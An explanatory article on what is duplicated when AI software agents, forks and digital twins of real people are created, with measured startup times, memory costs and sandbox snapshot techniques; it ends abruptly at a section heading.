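# How Fast Software Agents and Avatars Can Be Created and Copied, and What Copying at Scale Does

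## What is copied when a software agent is copied

A software agent is a computer program that carries out tasks for a person or an organisation, its principal, by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages. Most new agents are built around a large language model, an AI system that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Virtual assistants, coding agents, customer-service bots and digital doubles of real people are all software agents. Unlike a person or a robot, a software agent can be copied and the copy put to work within seconds, and thousands more can follow if there are enough chips to run them.

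For most software agents in use in 2026, copying duplicates very little. The new agent shares a great deal with the agents already running, so it is not the complete duplicate that the word "copying" suggests. How fast agents multiply, which mistakes they have in common and how they can be stopped all depend on what is duplicated and what is shared.

### An assistant with ten helpers

If someone asks an assistant which of ten long insurance policies cover flood damage, it might start ten helpers, give each of them one policy, and combine their short reports into an answer. Such arrangements are routine. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, lets 20 helpers run at once in a session unless the user changes the setting, according to the company's manual page *Create custom subagents*. Anthropic's research assistant normally starts three to five in parallel and more than ten for complex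 questions, according to *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). Early versions sometimes started 50 for a simple question.

The assistant runs on a model, a trained AI system stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and afterwards they are the same for every agent run from that model. To run the model, an operator loads the weights onto a group of chips, and each loaded set is called a replica. A large service runs many replicas of the same model and uses a program called a scheduler to pick one for each incoming request. *Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a scheduler and tests it on real agent traffic.

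One running session of the model, with its own task, is an instance. An instance that can act through tools is an agent, together with its instructions, memory and permissions. The text that an instance is working from is its context, and Zou and colleagues give a simple rule for how it grows:

next context = current context + the model's reply + the results of its tools + any new instruction from the user

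The model keeps nothing between requests, so the agent's software sends the whole text again every time, and a different replica of the model can handle each turn. One scheduler moves a session from a busy replica to an idle one when the wait would otherwise be long. An agent therefore has no fixed location. In their legal study *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) also note that a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world.

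Starting a helper, then, means writing and sending a new text, without copying the model. According to Anthropic, in Claude Code this text contains the helper's standing instructions, a message in which the assistant describes the task, and usually some project notes and a snapshot of the code's state. It does not include the earlier conversation, the files the assistant has already opened, or the assistant's own stored memory. Each helper also has its own list of tools and its own permissions, so a helper assigned to review a document can be prevented from changing it.

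Agents don't always use exactly the same weights. A helper may run on a different model from the assistant, often a smaller and cheaper one, in which case a replica of that model serves it. An operator can also run many agents on a single base model and give each one an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained for one speciality. *ForkKV* (2026) describes such a system. These agents still share nearly all of their weights.

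### What the helpers share and what each needs for itself

A replica usually serves many agents at once. In each step, the chips read the weights from memory once, and each agent that is producing text gains one token. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, measured how this sharing affects energy use, running a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on an Nvidia H100 chip. A step used 2.66 joules with one request in the batch and 9.15 joules with 256. Serving 256 sessions therefore took about three and a half times as much energy per step as serving one, whereas 256 separately loaded models would have used 256 times as much.

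The saving can be smaller. The energy used to read the weights is fixed and shared across requests, but each request also uses energy of its own, which grows with the length of the text. Across the workloads that Luo and colleagues tried with this model, the shared part ranged from 11% to 90% of the total. Agents tend to work from long texts, so the figure for 256 short requests overstates the saving for them.

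The chief thing that each agent needs for itself is a KV cache, the chip memory that holds its processed context. For every token, each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers, a "key" and a "value", which the model needs again for every later token. Without the cache, a replica would have to process the entire text afresh for each new word. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of the subject, gives the size in bytes:

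2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

A model built like Llama-3.1-70B, an open model with about 70 billion weights, has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel units within the layer), and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up roughly 10 gigabytes for a context of 32,000 tokens and 40 gigabytes for 128,000. If each of the ten insurance helpers works from 32,000 tokens, their caches take up about 100 gigabytes in total. The helpers share one copy of the weights, which takes up about 140 gigabytes. Ten full duplicates of the model would need about 1,400 gigabytes for the weights alone.

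Everything in an agent's KV cache can be recomputed from its context. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) describes how a server that runs short of memory can discard the cache and recompute it later, which only delays the agent. Agents whose texts begin the same way can also share the cache for that opening. *Learning Agent Execution for KV-Cache Management in Agentic Serving* (2026) points out that a helper's standing instructions rarely change, so their cache can be reused whenever someone starts the same helper, even for a different user.

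Helpers that only look things up need little more than this. A helper that runs programs also needs somewhere to run them, and the operator can supply a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with its own files. Giving ten helpers separate sandboxes creates ten sets of files, which is something like ordinary copying. Agents can also share a workspace. In Claude Code, a helper starts in the same folder as the assistant and works on a separate copy of the project only if it is configured to.

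The helpers described so far start with a nearly blank history. A fork instead splits a running agent into two or more that share the same past and then continue separately. This is the closest thing in current use to what people imagine when they hear that an agent has copied itself. A forked helper in Claude Code begins with the whole conversation up to that moment and the same instructions and tools, and its first request reuses the parent conversation's cache. Anthropic recommends forks when a fresh helper would need too much explanation or when the user wants to try several approaches from one starting point.

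Forks with identical tasks can still diverge. Anthropic reports that agents behave differently from run to run, even on the same prompt. Luo and colleagues mention one cause outside the agents themselves. The arithmetic in a batch gives very slightly different results depending on which other requests are in it, and these differences can change the length of an answer.

### Four meanings of "creating an agent"

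A company that announces it has created some number of agents could have done any of four things, which differ in what is new and how long they take.

| What someone does | What is new | What already exists | Rough time |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Opens a session | A context and its KV cache, sometimes a sandbox | Model, replica, usually a persona | Seconds |
| Defines a persona | A text of instructions, sometimes stored memory | Model, replica | Minutes |
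| Builds a virtual self | A persona made from one real person's words and records, often with a voice or face | Model, replica | Minutes to hours |
| Loads another replica | A further set of weights in chip memory | The model file | Minutes |

In the insurance example, the assistant opened ten sessions. Opening a session is quick because it is normally a warm start, with the weights and the workspace already loaded. A cold start, in which the operator must first load one or the other, takes longer. A session can also exist without running, as a text file on a disk. Claude Code keeps the transcript of a finished helper for 30 days by default, and the assistant can resume most kinds of helper with their full history.

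A persona is the set of instructions and memory that gives an instance a particular character. In Claude Code it is a short file with a name, a description, a list of permitted tools and a paragraph or two of instructions ("You are a code improvement specialist"). The program usually notices a new file within a few seconds. In October 2025 Anthropic still described the helpers defined by these files as "pre-configured AI personalities". Each use of the file opens a new instance, so one persona can have no instances running, or ten thousand. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that simultaneous instances of the same persona can hold contradictory beliefs. This is one reason why individuation, deciding what counts as one agent rather than several, is harder for software than for people.

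A virtual self is a persona, with or without a visible figure, that someone builds to stand in for a particular real person. It differs from other personas in using material about that person, and gathering and preparing this material takes much of the time needed to build it. Once the virtual self exists, opening another session of it is as quick as for any other persona.

Loading another replica is the only one of the four operations that duplicates the weights, but it doesn't create an agent. It gives the operator capacity for more sessions. A replica with no requests to serve sits idle and draws power.

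A count of agents can be very misleading if it doesn't specify what was counted. A million agents might mean a million personas that users have written and mostly forgotten, a million sessions over a month, or a million sessions at the same moment. Only the last is a good guide to how many chips are in use. Total and simultaneous counts can differ widely even within one user's session. Claude Code limits how many helpers run at once but not how many the assistant may start in total, so a long session can use several hundred helpers without ever having more than 20 running.

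### Agents with a face, and agents with a body

The ten insurance helpers have no visible form, but other agents appear through an avatar, a figure that people can see or hear. In *Realizing the value of Digital Entities in the era of AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Beckley, Schilling and Thomas similarly divide what they call digital entities into chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and "embodied" entities. "Embodied" here refers to a figure on a screen, not a physical body.

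The avatar is a separate layer on top of the agent. An operator can change the face without changing the agent's instructions or memory, and can use the same face in thousands of sessions at once. Drawing a moving, speaking figure takes extra computing power, so an agent with an avatar costs more to run than the same agent in a text window. An avatar may also have no agent behind it, since Beckley and colleagues include human-controlled characters among avatars.

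A robot's control software is as easy to copy as any other program, but each additional robot needs its own motors, sensors and batteries, and somebody has to build it.

### Where the interest in copyable minds comes from

The idea predates language models. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) applied it to "uploads", computer models of individual human brains. He argued that fast and cheap replication could once again make Darwinian evolution a strong influence on human values. Uploads that valued life even when it was hard or short would multiply quickly, increasing the supply of workers and lowering wages even as total wealth rose. His later book *The Age of Em* takes the idea further, describing how one emulated worker, or "em", could be trained for a job and then copied a million times to create a workforce.

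Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, extended the argument from emulated brains to digital minds of any design. They wrote that software can be reproduced exactly, quickly and easily, "provided computer hardware is available". This condition limits copying less than it seems to, because people will keep building hardware as long as the minds running on it earn more than it costs. The population could then grow exponentially until some other limit stopped it, and competition could push wages down to the cost of keeping a machine running, which may be too little for a human to live on. They also noted that an operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a fully capable copy of the newest edition, whereas human parents wait nine months for a baby. In a footnote, they left open whether an exact copy of a mind would be a new person or the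 same person running twice. Much of the paper concerns what humans might owe digital minds, which presupposes that some could have moral status, but its points about speed and number do not depend on that assumption.

Agents built on language models fit these forecasts only in part. An em holds a worker's skill, character and memories together, so copying it copies all three. In today's agents, the general skill is in the weights, which all the agents share, while the history of the job is stored separately in the context, which a new agent may or may not receive. A copy therefore takes fewer resources than Hanson supposed, since a million agents do not need a million sets of weights. The usual copy is also less complete, because a freshly started helper has the original's general ability but none of its experience on the task. A fork supplies that experience but needs a longer context.

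The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton describes another advantage of digital copies in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), which is that they can share what they learn. Thousands of identical copies can each train on different data and average the resulting changes to their weights, so that every copy gains what any one of them learned. Hinton contrasts this with hardware whose knowledge depends on the peculiarities of one particular device. That knowledge is lost when the device fails unless a newer device has already learned to imitate its outputs, a process he calls slow and painful.

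This averaging happens during training, however, and the ten insurance helpers' weights stay fixed while they work. Each helper sends the assistant a short written report of what it finds about its policy, as one clerk might to another. A helper started the next day does not have this information unless someone has saved it to a memory that the new helper loads. The kind of sharing Hinton describes can happen only if the developer uses records of such work to train a new version of the model. Every agent run from that version would then benefit.

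## How a new instance starts, and how long each step takes

When the insurance assistant starts a helper, the helper usually takes its first action, such as opening its policy, a few seconds later. Before that, a service has to accept the request and find a replica with room for it. The replica then processes the helper's text and writes an instruction for a tool, and a sandbox has to be ready to carry out that instruction. Writing the instruction usually takes longest if everything is already loaded, but if the model isn't loaded, getting it ready takes far longer than all the other steps together.

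### From the request to the first action

The request first has to reach the service. In *Warm Pools*, Limaye describes software he built for running agents in virtual machines. He gives typical times for opening a connection: 5–20 milliseconds to look up the address, 10–50 to make contact and 50–150 to agree on encryption, for a total of 65–220. His software makes contact with the model provider in advance, which leaves only the encryption step.

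The next step is admission, in which the service checks who is asking and whether it has room. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this step for the platform that supplies sandboxes to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. One component checks the caller's identity and permissions. A second picks a few suitable machines at random and chooses the least busy. Because the second component works from slightly old information, the chosen machine then checks its own capacity and rejects the request if it is full. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company's report on one of its models, explains that DeepSeek accepts the old information so that it can place very large numbers of sandboxes. A request to a model goes through similar checks before a scheduler picks a replica. The request passes straight through if there is spare capacity, but otherwise it can wait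 in a queue for as long as the shortage lasts.

The replica then processes the context and fills the KV cache. Finn, in *Inference Arithmetic*, gives a simple estimate of the time:

processing time = (2 × tokens × number of weights + attention) / operations per second

The factor of 2 is there because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition for every token. Attention, the work of relating each token to the others, grows with the square of the number of tokens. A model with about 70 billion weights takes 36.6 milliseconds to process 1,024 tokens on hardware that performs 3,958 trillion operations a second.

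Agents tend to work from longer texts. The recorded coding sessions behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, a benchmark of hardware for agents, have a mean input of about 27,000 tokens. By Finn's formula, processing that input takes 1.4 seconds, about a third of it for attention. Finn adds that real systems reach only 20–50% of their theoretical peak throughput, so 3 to 7 seconds is more realistic. A new helper usually starts with a shorter text and can often reuse the cache for its standing instructions.

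The time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first word of the reply. *InstantInfer* (2026) reports times of 0.08–0.81 seconds for requests of length 1,000 to several popular models that were already loaded.

An agent can act only once the model has finished writing the instruction, which takes longer than producing the first token. In Finn's example, with 64 sessions sharing the hardware, each token takes at least 12.75 milliseconds. A 100-token instruction takes about 1.3 seconds, and 1,000 tokens of reasoning beforehand add another 13 seconds. Writing tokens therefore normally takes up most of the time in a warm start. The main exception is a very long context with little reasoning.

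The operator can prepare the sandbox in the meantime. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a service at Amazon that creates sandboxes for training coding agents. Taking a ready sandbox from a pool took a median of 0.12 seconds, compared with 6.2 seconds for creating one on demand. *Readie* (2026) reports 0.29–0.42 seconds for restoring a code sandbox from a saved copy.

The agent also needs a working connection to its tools. An early version of Amazon's service gave each sandbox its own network route, and the first command succeeded 2.3 seconds after the sandbox was ready. Connecting directly to the sandbox's address cut this to 0.05 seconds. Once the connection works, a command that does nothing takes 2 milliseconds, though useful commands take longer. Artificial Analysis uses tool-call delays based on real calls, with a median of about 1 second and a maximum of 5 seconds.

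These proportions persist after the first action. In traces from two of Amazon's training campaigns, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their lifetimes waiting for the model to produce the next step. Once sandboxes start in under a second, making them start faster therefore does little for a single agent, although it can matter a great deal when thousands start together.

### When the model has to be loaded first

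*InstantInfer* lists four situations in which a request has to wait for a cold start because no loaded replica is available. A provider may have unloaded a rarely used model to free its chips for other models. A burst of requests may exceed what the loaded replicas can handle. A developer may have changed the weights or settings, so the model has to be loaded again. A replica may have crashed.

The simplest estimate of that wait is the time needed to move the weights into the chips' memory:

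loading time = bytes of weights / bandwidth

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte and loads in 100 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second. A model like Llama-3.1-70B, which takes up 140 gigabytes, loads in 14 seconds at the same speed. The slowest link between the storage and the chips limits the loading speed.

Moving the weights is only part of a cold start, and a minor part for small models. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports times for complete starts on servers that had never run the models before. The tests used vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving language models, with ServerlessLLM, a 2024 system for starting models on demand. Starts took from 57 seconds for a model with 1.3 billion weights to 85 seconds for one with 14 billion, and loading the weights took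 only 5–11% of that time.

For Qwen2.5-7B, a start took 74.3 seconds:

| Stage | Seconds |
| :- | -: |
| Compiling the model's code for the chip | 24.4 |
| Setting up the engine that runs the model | 17.2 |
| Running a trial to find how much memory is left for KV caches | 12.6 |
| Starting the program | 7.5 |
| Loading the weights | 6.9 |
| Remaining work, chiefly recording the chip's routine for later reuse | about 6 |

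*Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) measured a much shorter start of 20.3 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights. The test used an older version of vLLM, with the model's files already in the server's main memory, and left out delays from remote storage and networks. Start-up time also varied more than fourfold across nine successive releases of vLLM, so figures like these go out of date quickly. Both studies found the same main sources of delay. In *Breaking the Ice*, the server's ordinary processor, not the AI chip, limited the speed of four of the six stages.

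Loading the weights matters for the largest models, because loading time grows in direct proportion to model size, as Kabakibo and colleagues confirmed, while the rest of the start-up work grows more slowly. In Kim and colleagues' tests, total start-up time rose by only half when model size rose about elevenfold. At 10 gigabytes per second, loading a trillion-weight model would take 100 seconds, longer than the entire start-up of the 14-billion-weight model.

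ServerlessLLM, one of several ways to shorten the transfer, keeps copies of the weights on each server, in main memory and on fast disks, so that they don't have to cross the network. This works well when the server already has the model in memory. But Kim and colleagues cite a record of real use in which the model wasn't in memory for 20–46% of ServerlessLLM's loads. This happened most often when one model was expanding to several servers, as it does when the number of agents rises suddenly.

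A second approach is to fetch from many places at once. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes HydraServe, which spreads the fetching over several servers and does other start-up work while the data arrives. It also reports that another system, FlashServe, cut the delay by a factor of up to 49 compared with loading from remote storage, and by a factor of 3.3 compared with ServerlessLLM.

The fastest transfers go directly from one machine's memory to another's. *Foundry* (2026) cites a system that loads a trillion-weight model this way in under 2 seconds. At one byte per weight, this requires more than 500 gigabytes per second, fifty times the bandwidth in the example above, which implies many parallel links. This method also requires a machine that already has the weights in memory, so it speeds up later replicas more reliably than the first.

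Once the transfer is fast, the other stages take up a larger share of the startup time. Much of this work gives the same result on every server, yet each server repeats it. Kim and colleagues' own system lets the first server store its results in a pool of memory that the others can read. For Qwen2.5-7B, sharing 34 megabytes of compiled code saved 27.2 seconds, and sharing a 748-byte description of the model saved 10 seconds. Each server also keeps a partly started program ready to run whichever model is needed next. Together these changes reduced cold starts to 11–21 seconds. The test used only two servers and imitated the shared memory pool with other hardware, so the gain in a large data centre is uncertain.

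### Restoring virtual machines from snapshots

Sandboxes have their own cold start. An ordinary container, the lightest common kind of sandbox, shares a kernel (the core of the operating system) with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel could let one agent's code interfere with another's. A virtual machine is safer because it has its own kernel, but a conventional one starts slowly and uses a lot of memory. Firecracker, which Amazon released in 2018 and uses for its Lambda service, made virtual machines small enough for short tasks.

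The usual way to start such a machine quickly is to start one, save its state as a snapshot, and restore later machines from that. A complete snapshot contains the state of the processor and devices, the contents of memory, and the disk, according to *sandboxing agents part 2* on Cortex's engineering blog. A restored machine continues from the moment of saving, with its programs already running. Cortex's agents spent most of their time waiting for users, so its engineers also wanted to use snapshots to save a sandbox, shut it down, and restore it when the user came back.

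A host computer can restore a thousand machines from one copy of the saved memory. It divides the memory into small blocks called pages and lets all the machines read the same ones. Before a machine changes a page, the host gives it a private copy, so the others still read the original. With this technique, called copy-on-write, each machine uses extra memory only for the pages it changes.

*Six Numbers from Running 1,500 AI Agents Simultaneously* (Limaye, 2026) reports restoring 1,500 virtual machines on one Amazon server in 0.42 seconds. All of them were restored from one 99-megabyte snapshot, which Limaye saved after starting Python, the programming language his agents use. Starting Python afresh takes about 200 milliseconds, so 1,500 starts in a row would have taken about five minutes.

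The 1,500 machines used 139 gigabytes of memory while working, or about 93 megabytes each. A standard tool for measuring memory reported 290 gigabytes because, Limaye explains, it counted the shared snapshot once for every machine. The difference is close to 1,500 times 99 megabytes, which supports that explanation. An idle machine used only 3 megabytes, so nearly all of the memory was used for what the agents did after they started.

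These figures come from the system's own developer. Each virtual machine ran the program that controls one agent, and that program called a language model over the internet instead of running one on the server. The 0.42 seconds also excludes the time to load any other software an agent needed, because the snapshot contained only Python and its standard library. Limaye could have taken the snapshot later, after that software had loaded, but each type of agent would then have needed its own snapshot.

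A platform must also choose how much of the disk to load in advance. Huang and colleagues found that the containers they sampled read only 4–13% of the data in their disk images, the packages of files from which containers start. DeepSeek's platform therefore fetches each part of an image only when a program reads it. In a test, fetching whole images first made the work take 1.7 times as long.

### Forking a running agent

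A snapshot of a fresh machine gives every new agent the same blank starting point. A fork starts from the middle of a task, so the new agents need the original's context and, if they run programs, its files and running processes. They can share some of this state and the operator has to duplicate some of it, but anything involving the world outside the sandbox needs more care.

Forks can share the KV cache of their common history. For a model built like Llama-3.1-70B, the cache for a 128,000-token history takes up about 40 gigabytes, so ten forks with separate caches would need about 400. With sharing, the forks need the 40 gigabytes once, plus about a third of a gigabyte for every 1,000 tokens each fork adds. They also avoid processing the history again, which by Finn's formula would take at least 15 seconds per fork.

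This saving requires the forks to begin with the same text and run on the same weights. A token's keys and values depend on all the text before it, so changing one word near the beginning makes the rest of the cache useless. If the scheduler sends a fork to a different replica, that replica must either receive a copy of the cache or compute it again.

Files can't be shared in the same way, because forks that edit the same file would overwrite each other's work. Copying only the files is often not enough. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that two well-known systems for coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, can fork only by stopping the sandbox, saving its files and starting it again, which loses whatever its programs had in memory. A fork might then have to reload its data and rerun its earlier commands to get back to where it was.

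Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, used recorded coding tasks to measure how long different methods take to return to a saved point. Copying files and repeating earlier commands took 14.2 seconds. E2B and CubeSandbox, which restore whole virtual machines, took 425 and 644 milliseconds. The paper's own system took 1.86 milliseconds.

The difference arises because DeltaBox saves only what changed since the previous step. On average, a step altered 12.2% of the memory used by the agent's programs and about 0.005% of its files. DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files and puts an empty layer on top for new changes. It also keeps a frozen copy of the running program from which new copies can branch, again by copy-on-write. Creating up to 64 forks took 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds per fork.

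DeltaBox is faster partly because its forks stay inside one virtual machine and share its kernel. *Aquifer* (2026) explains that a separate virtual machine needs its own kernel and virtual devices, which copying a program can't supply. Forking inside one machine therefore suits several attempts at a single task, but it offers weaker protection than separate machines would if the forks belong to people who don't trust one another.

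None of these methods can safely duplicate the agent's interactions with other computers, such as an open connection. The server at the other end has a record of one conversation, and two forks writing to the same connection would jumble their messages. Dong and colleagues keep connections to the model service in a separate program that they don't fork.

Passwords and access keys are a greater risk because they still work after being copied. If a key is in memory when someone takes a snapshot, every agent restored from that snapshot has it. The agents can then act under one identity, so an outside service's records may not show which agent did what, and cancelling the key stops them all. Limaye's software avoids this by supplying the key with the task, after the snapshot. Amazon's service gives each sandbox its own access token, which Yan and colleagues introduced after finding that an unrelated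 program on the same cluster could run commands inside sandboxes. The numbers a machine uses to generate random values need similar care, since two machines restored from one snapshot could otherwise produce identical secret keys.

Two forks could both complete a transaction that the agent left unfinished, such as a bank transfer it had prepared but not confirmed. A fork may also repeat a completed action if it starts from a point before that action. Suppose an agent emails an insurer, and the user then starts a fork from just before the email. Restoring the files doesn't recall the email, and nothing in the fork's context shows that it was sent, so the fork may send another.

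Even a single agent faces a version of this problem when a command times out, because part of the command may already have run. Yan and colleagues' software therefore never repeats a timed-out command automatically. Repeating it would be safe if the receiving program could recognise duplicates, for example by a unique number attached to each request. Forks would need the same protection for any outside action that should happen only once.

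### Starting 1,000 agents at once

When an operator starts 1,000 agents together, they all compete for the same chips and services. Suppose each agent has a 27,000-token context, and the first 25,000 tokens are instructions and documents that are the same for every agent. The operator has 20 replicas of Finn's 70-billion-weight model, so each replica serves 50 agents. Each agent needs a sandbox and begins with a 100-token instruction to a tool.

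The estimates below combine Finn's formulas with the measurements by Kim and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues. For the formulas, the speed of processing the contexts is 20–50% of peak. In the cold case, each server has its own copy of the weights on disk.

| Step | One agent, warm | Last of 1,000, warm | Last of 1,000, cold |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Load and prepare the model | None | None | About 85 seconds or more |
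| Process the context | 0.2–0.5 seconds | 11–26 seconds | 13–33 seconds |
| Write the first instruction | At least 1.3 seconds | At least 1.3 seconds | At least 1.3 seconds |
| Get a sandbox | 0.12 seconds | 0.12 seconds, if 1,000 are waiting | 32–36 seconds, while the model loads |

In the warm case, the last agent acts within about half a minute, most of it spent waiting behind the 49 others on its replica. In the cold case, it takes at least a minute and a half, and probably closer to two minutes. The 85-second estimate is based on preparation taking about as long as it did for Kim and colleagues' 14-billion-weight model, which is optimistic for a model five times as large. It is also based on each server reading its own copy of the weights at 10 gigabytes per second. If all 20 servers shared one link of that speed, moving 1,400 gigabytes would take 140 seconds instead of 7, and the last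 agent would wait about four minutes.

This estimate leaves out every limit on how fast the operator may make requests. Yan and colleagues first used a hosted Amazon service for running code, which by default allowed each account 30 session starts per second and 1,000 simultaneous sessions. At that rate, starting the full 1,000 takes 33 seconds. Stopping sessions can also be a bottleneck. When many tasks ended together, requests to stop sessions reached about 117 per second, including repeats, and some tasks timed out.

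Operators also deliberately delay starting new instances. Yan and colleagues created two batches of 1,000 sandboxes at 10 per second. In the better batch, the median wait was 56 seconds, including 50 seconds waiting for permission to start. Spacing out requests can still get them finished sooner, because too many at once overwhelm the systems that approve and connect each sandbox. In a test with 10,000 simultaneous requests, one open-source system delivered 1,124 usable sandboxes with its default settings. After Yan and colleagues added pacing and retries, it delivered all 10,000.

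Startup speed and reliability also depend on how the sandboxes are distributed across machines. In the other batch of 1,000, the standard scheduler put up to 65 new sandboxes on one machine, and 254 failed to get a network address on the first attempt. In the better batch, the team put at most three sandboxes on each machine, and none failed. The slowest 1% of that batch took at least 8 seconds to become ready, compared with at least 57 seconds under the standard scheduler.

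Full chips cause a different kind of delay. Suppose each replica has 90 gigabytes of memory left for KV caches. When the agents share the cache for their common 25,000 tokens, 50 of them need about 41 gigabytes. Without sharing, each needs almost 9 gigabytes, so only ten fit on a replica and 800 of the 1,000 have to wait for others to finish. Faster loading doesn't help if there are no free chips to load another replica onto. (How many agents a chip can sustain is a separate calculation.)

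A pool of ready sandboxes helps only until it is empty. In one of Yan and colleagues' experiments, the pool held at most 32 sandboxes and added a new one about every three seconds. Half of the requests had to wait, and their median wait was 39 seconds. If 1,000 agents depended on that pool alone and kept their sandboxes, the last would wait nearly an hour. A larger pool avoids the wait but costs money even when idle. In another experiment, keeping sandboxes ready multiplied the processor time the team had to reserve by almost two and a half. DeepSeek's platform, by contrast, creates more than 5,000 sandboxes per second across about 160 machines, so it would take a fifth of a second to create 1,000 more.

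The last bottleneck is any outside service that all the agents use. Some are easy to overlook. In one of Amazon's training campaigns, 99.5% of the failures to obtain a sandbox happened because the cluster couldn't reach a small service that approves new sandboxes. Agents can reduce the load by sharing answers. Limaye's 1,500 agents used a common store of internet addresses, so a single lookup served them all. But if each of 1,000 agents needs a different page from a website that answers ten requests per second, the last page arrives after 100 seconds, however quickly the agents started.

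## How a virtual self or avatar of a real person is made

The simplest virtual self is a persona made of text. Its maker can add a searchable memory, an adapter trained on the person's writing, a cloned voice, and a face or body. The maker does this work only once, for the first copy, because each later copy needs only a new session.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, made virtual selves from little more than text. They recruited 1,052 people who together resembled the US population, and paid each $60 for a two-hour interview and a set of questionnaires and experiments. An AI interviewer asked aloud about their life stories and their views on social issues, and made up follow-up questions based on their answers. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To question someone's virtual self, the researchers put that person's whole transcript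 into the model's context and instructed the model to answer as that person.

They then gave the people and their virtual selves the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Since people don't always repeat their own answers, the participants answered again two weeks later, and the researchers scored each virtual self against that standard:

normalised accuracy = share of the person's answers that the virtual self matched / share that the person matched two weeks later

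On average, the virtual selves matched 69% of people's answers, while the people matched 81% of their own when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 85%, the paper's best-known result, which is easy to misread as the share of answers the virtual selves got right. Virtual selves built only from a person's age, gender, race and political views scored 71% on the same measure, so the two-hour interview added about 14 points.

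### Collecting the material

Researchers can build a virtual self, which they usually call a "digital twin", from questionnaires instead of interviews. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used people's answers to more than 500 questions, given over four surveys that took about 145 minutes in total. Researchers can also use records that already exist. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins of 500 people from a German household survey that has run for 41 years.

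Private messages are another ready-made source. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), the lead author made a copy of himself from 434,085 messages, sent and received on six services between 2013 and 2024. He added a 20-minute personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography, which took him an hour to write. He also had to sort the messages by hand and remove sensitive ones, which meant rereading exchanges with former partners and with friends who had died. The two dating services he had used exported only his side of each conversation.

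What people say about themselves can be incomplete or wrong. Participants in *Cloning the Self for Mental Well-Being* (2026) warned that people withhold uncomfortable details and have biased memories of their past selves. One gave the example of someone who decides they are a narcissist after a partner says so.

More material helps only up to a point. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy in a later rerun of the test fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A 24-minute interview might not do as well, though, because random deletion leaves something from every topic. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that adding older messages from one volunteer stopped helping after about eight years' worth, perhaps because the oldest messages no longer resembled the volunteer. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues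 (2026) had models fill in a personality questionnaire on behalf of Facebook users. Giving the models a user's posts did not consistently improve the answers, and giving them more posts did not reliably reduce the errors. Those tests used older models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, but they suggest that a large archive is of little use if it rarely covers what the virtual self will be asked about.

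### Writing the persona and building a memory

Once the material is ready, the persona is quick to write. Wellyanto's was about 5,800 tokens long and contained instructions, personality scores turned into adjectives, notes on his writing style, and the autobiography. A model can do some of this work. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park's team had a model read each interview and assess the person as a social psychologist, economist or other expert might.

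Whether a summary can replace the original material seems to depend on what is being summarised. Park and colleagues lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when they reduced the interviews to bullet points. But Kinzinger and Hartmann got better results from the raw list of a person's survey answers than from a written portrait based on them, with all three models they tried. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes the same difference in earlier research. This may be because interviews contain much more padding than lists of survey answers.

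An archive of 434,085 messages is too long to fit in a language model's context, so the maker turns it into a searchable memory. Wellyanto's software cut the conversations into 500-token pieces and converted each piece into a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings had similar numbers. Before each reply, it found the 50 pieces closest in meaning to the current conversation and added them to the context. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation.

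The times for this virtual self show how different the first copy is from later ones:

| Step | First copy | Each later copy |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Personality test | About 20 minutes | None |
| Autobiography | 1 hour | None |
| Indexing the messages for search | About 4 hours | None |
| Searching the memory | 1.1 seconds per reply | 1.1 seconds per reply |
| Writing a reply | About 11 seconds | About 11 seconds |

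Each reply cost 3.9 cents. About 25,000 of the 31,000 tokens in the context were old messages, and the selection of messages changed every turn, so the system could reuse the KV cache only for the fixed text, and only if that text came first.

In one stage of the study, Wellyanto and his virtual self each had to chat with two people at the same time. Wellyanto switched between two open chat windows, while a separate instance of the virtual self handled each conversation.

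A searchable memory doesn't guarantee that the virtual self will use the right facts. When a conversation turned to New Orleans, where Wellyanto and one friend had been to a bachelor party, Wellyanto responded and the virtual self did not. In another conversation, the virtual self brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason. It also overdid his style, and friends noticed that it used too many emojis and sent a greeting three times in the same format, although its instructions forbade repeated messages.

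### Training an adapter

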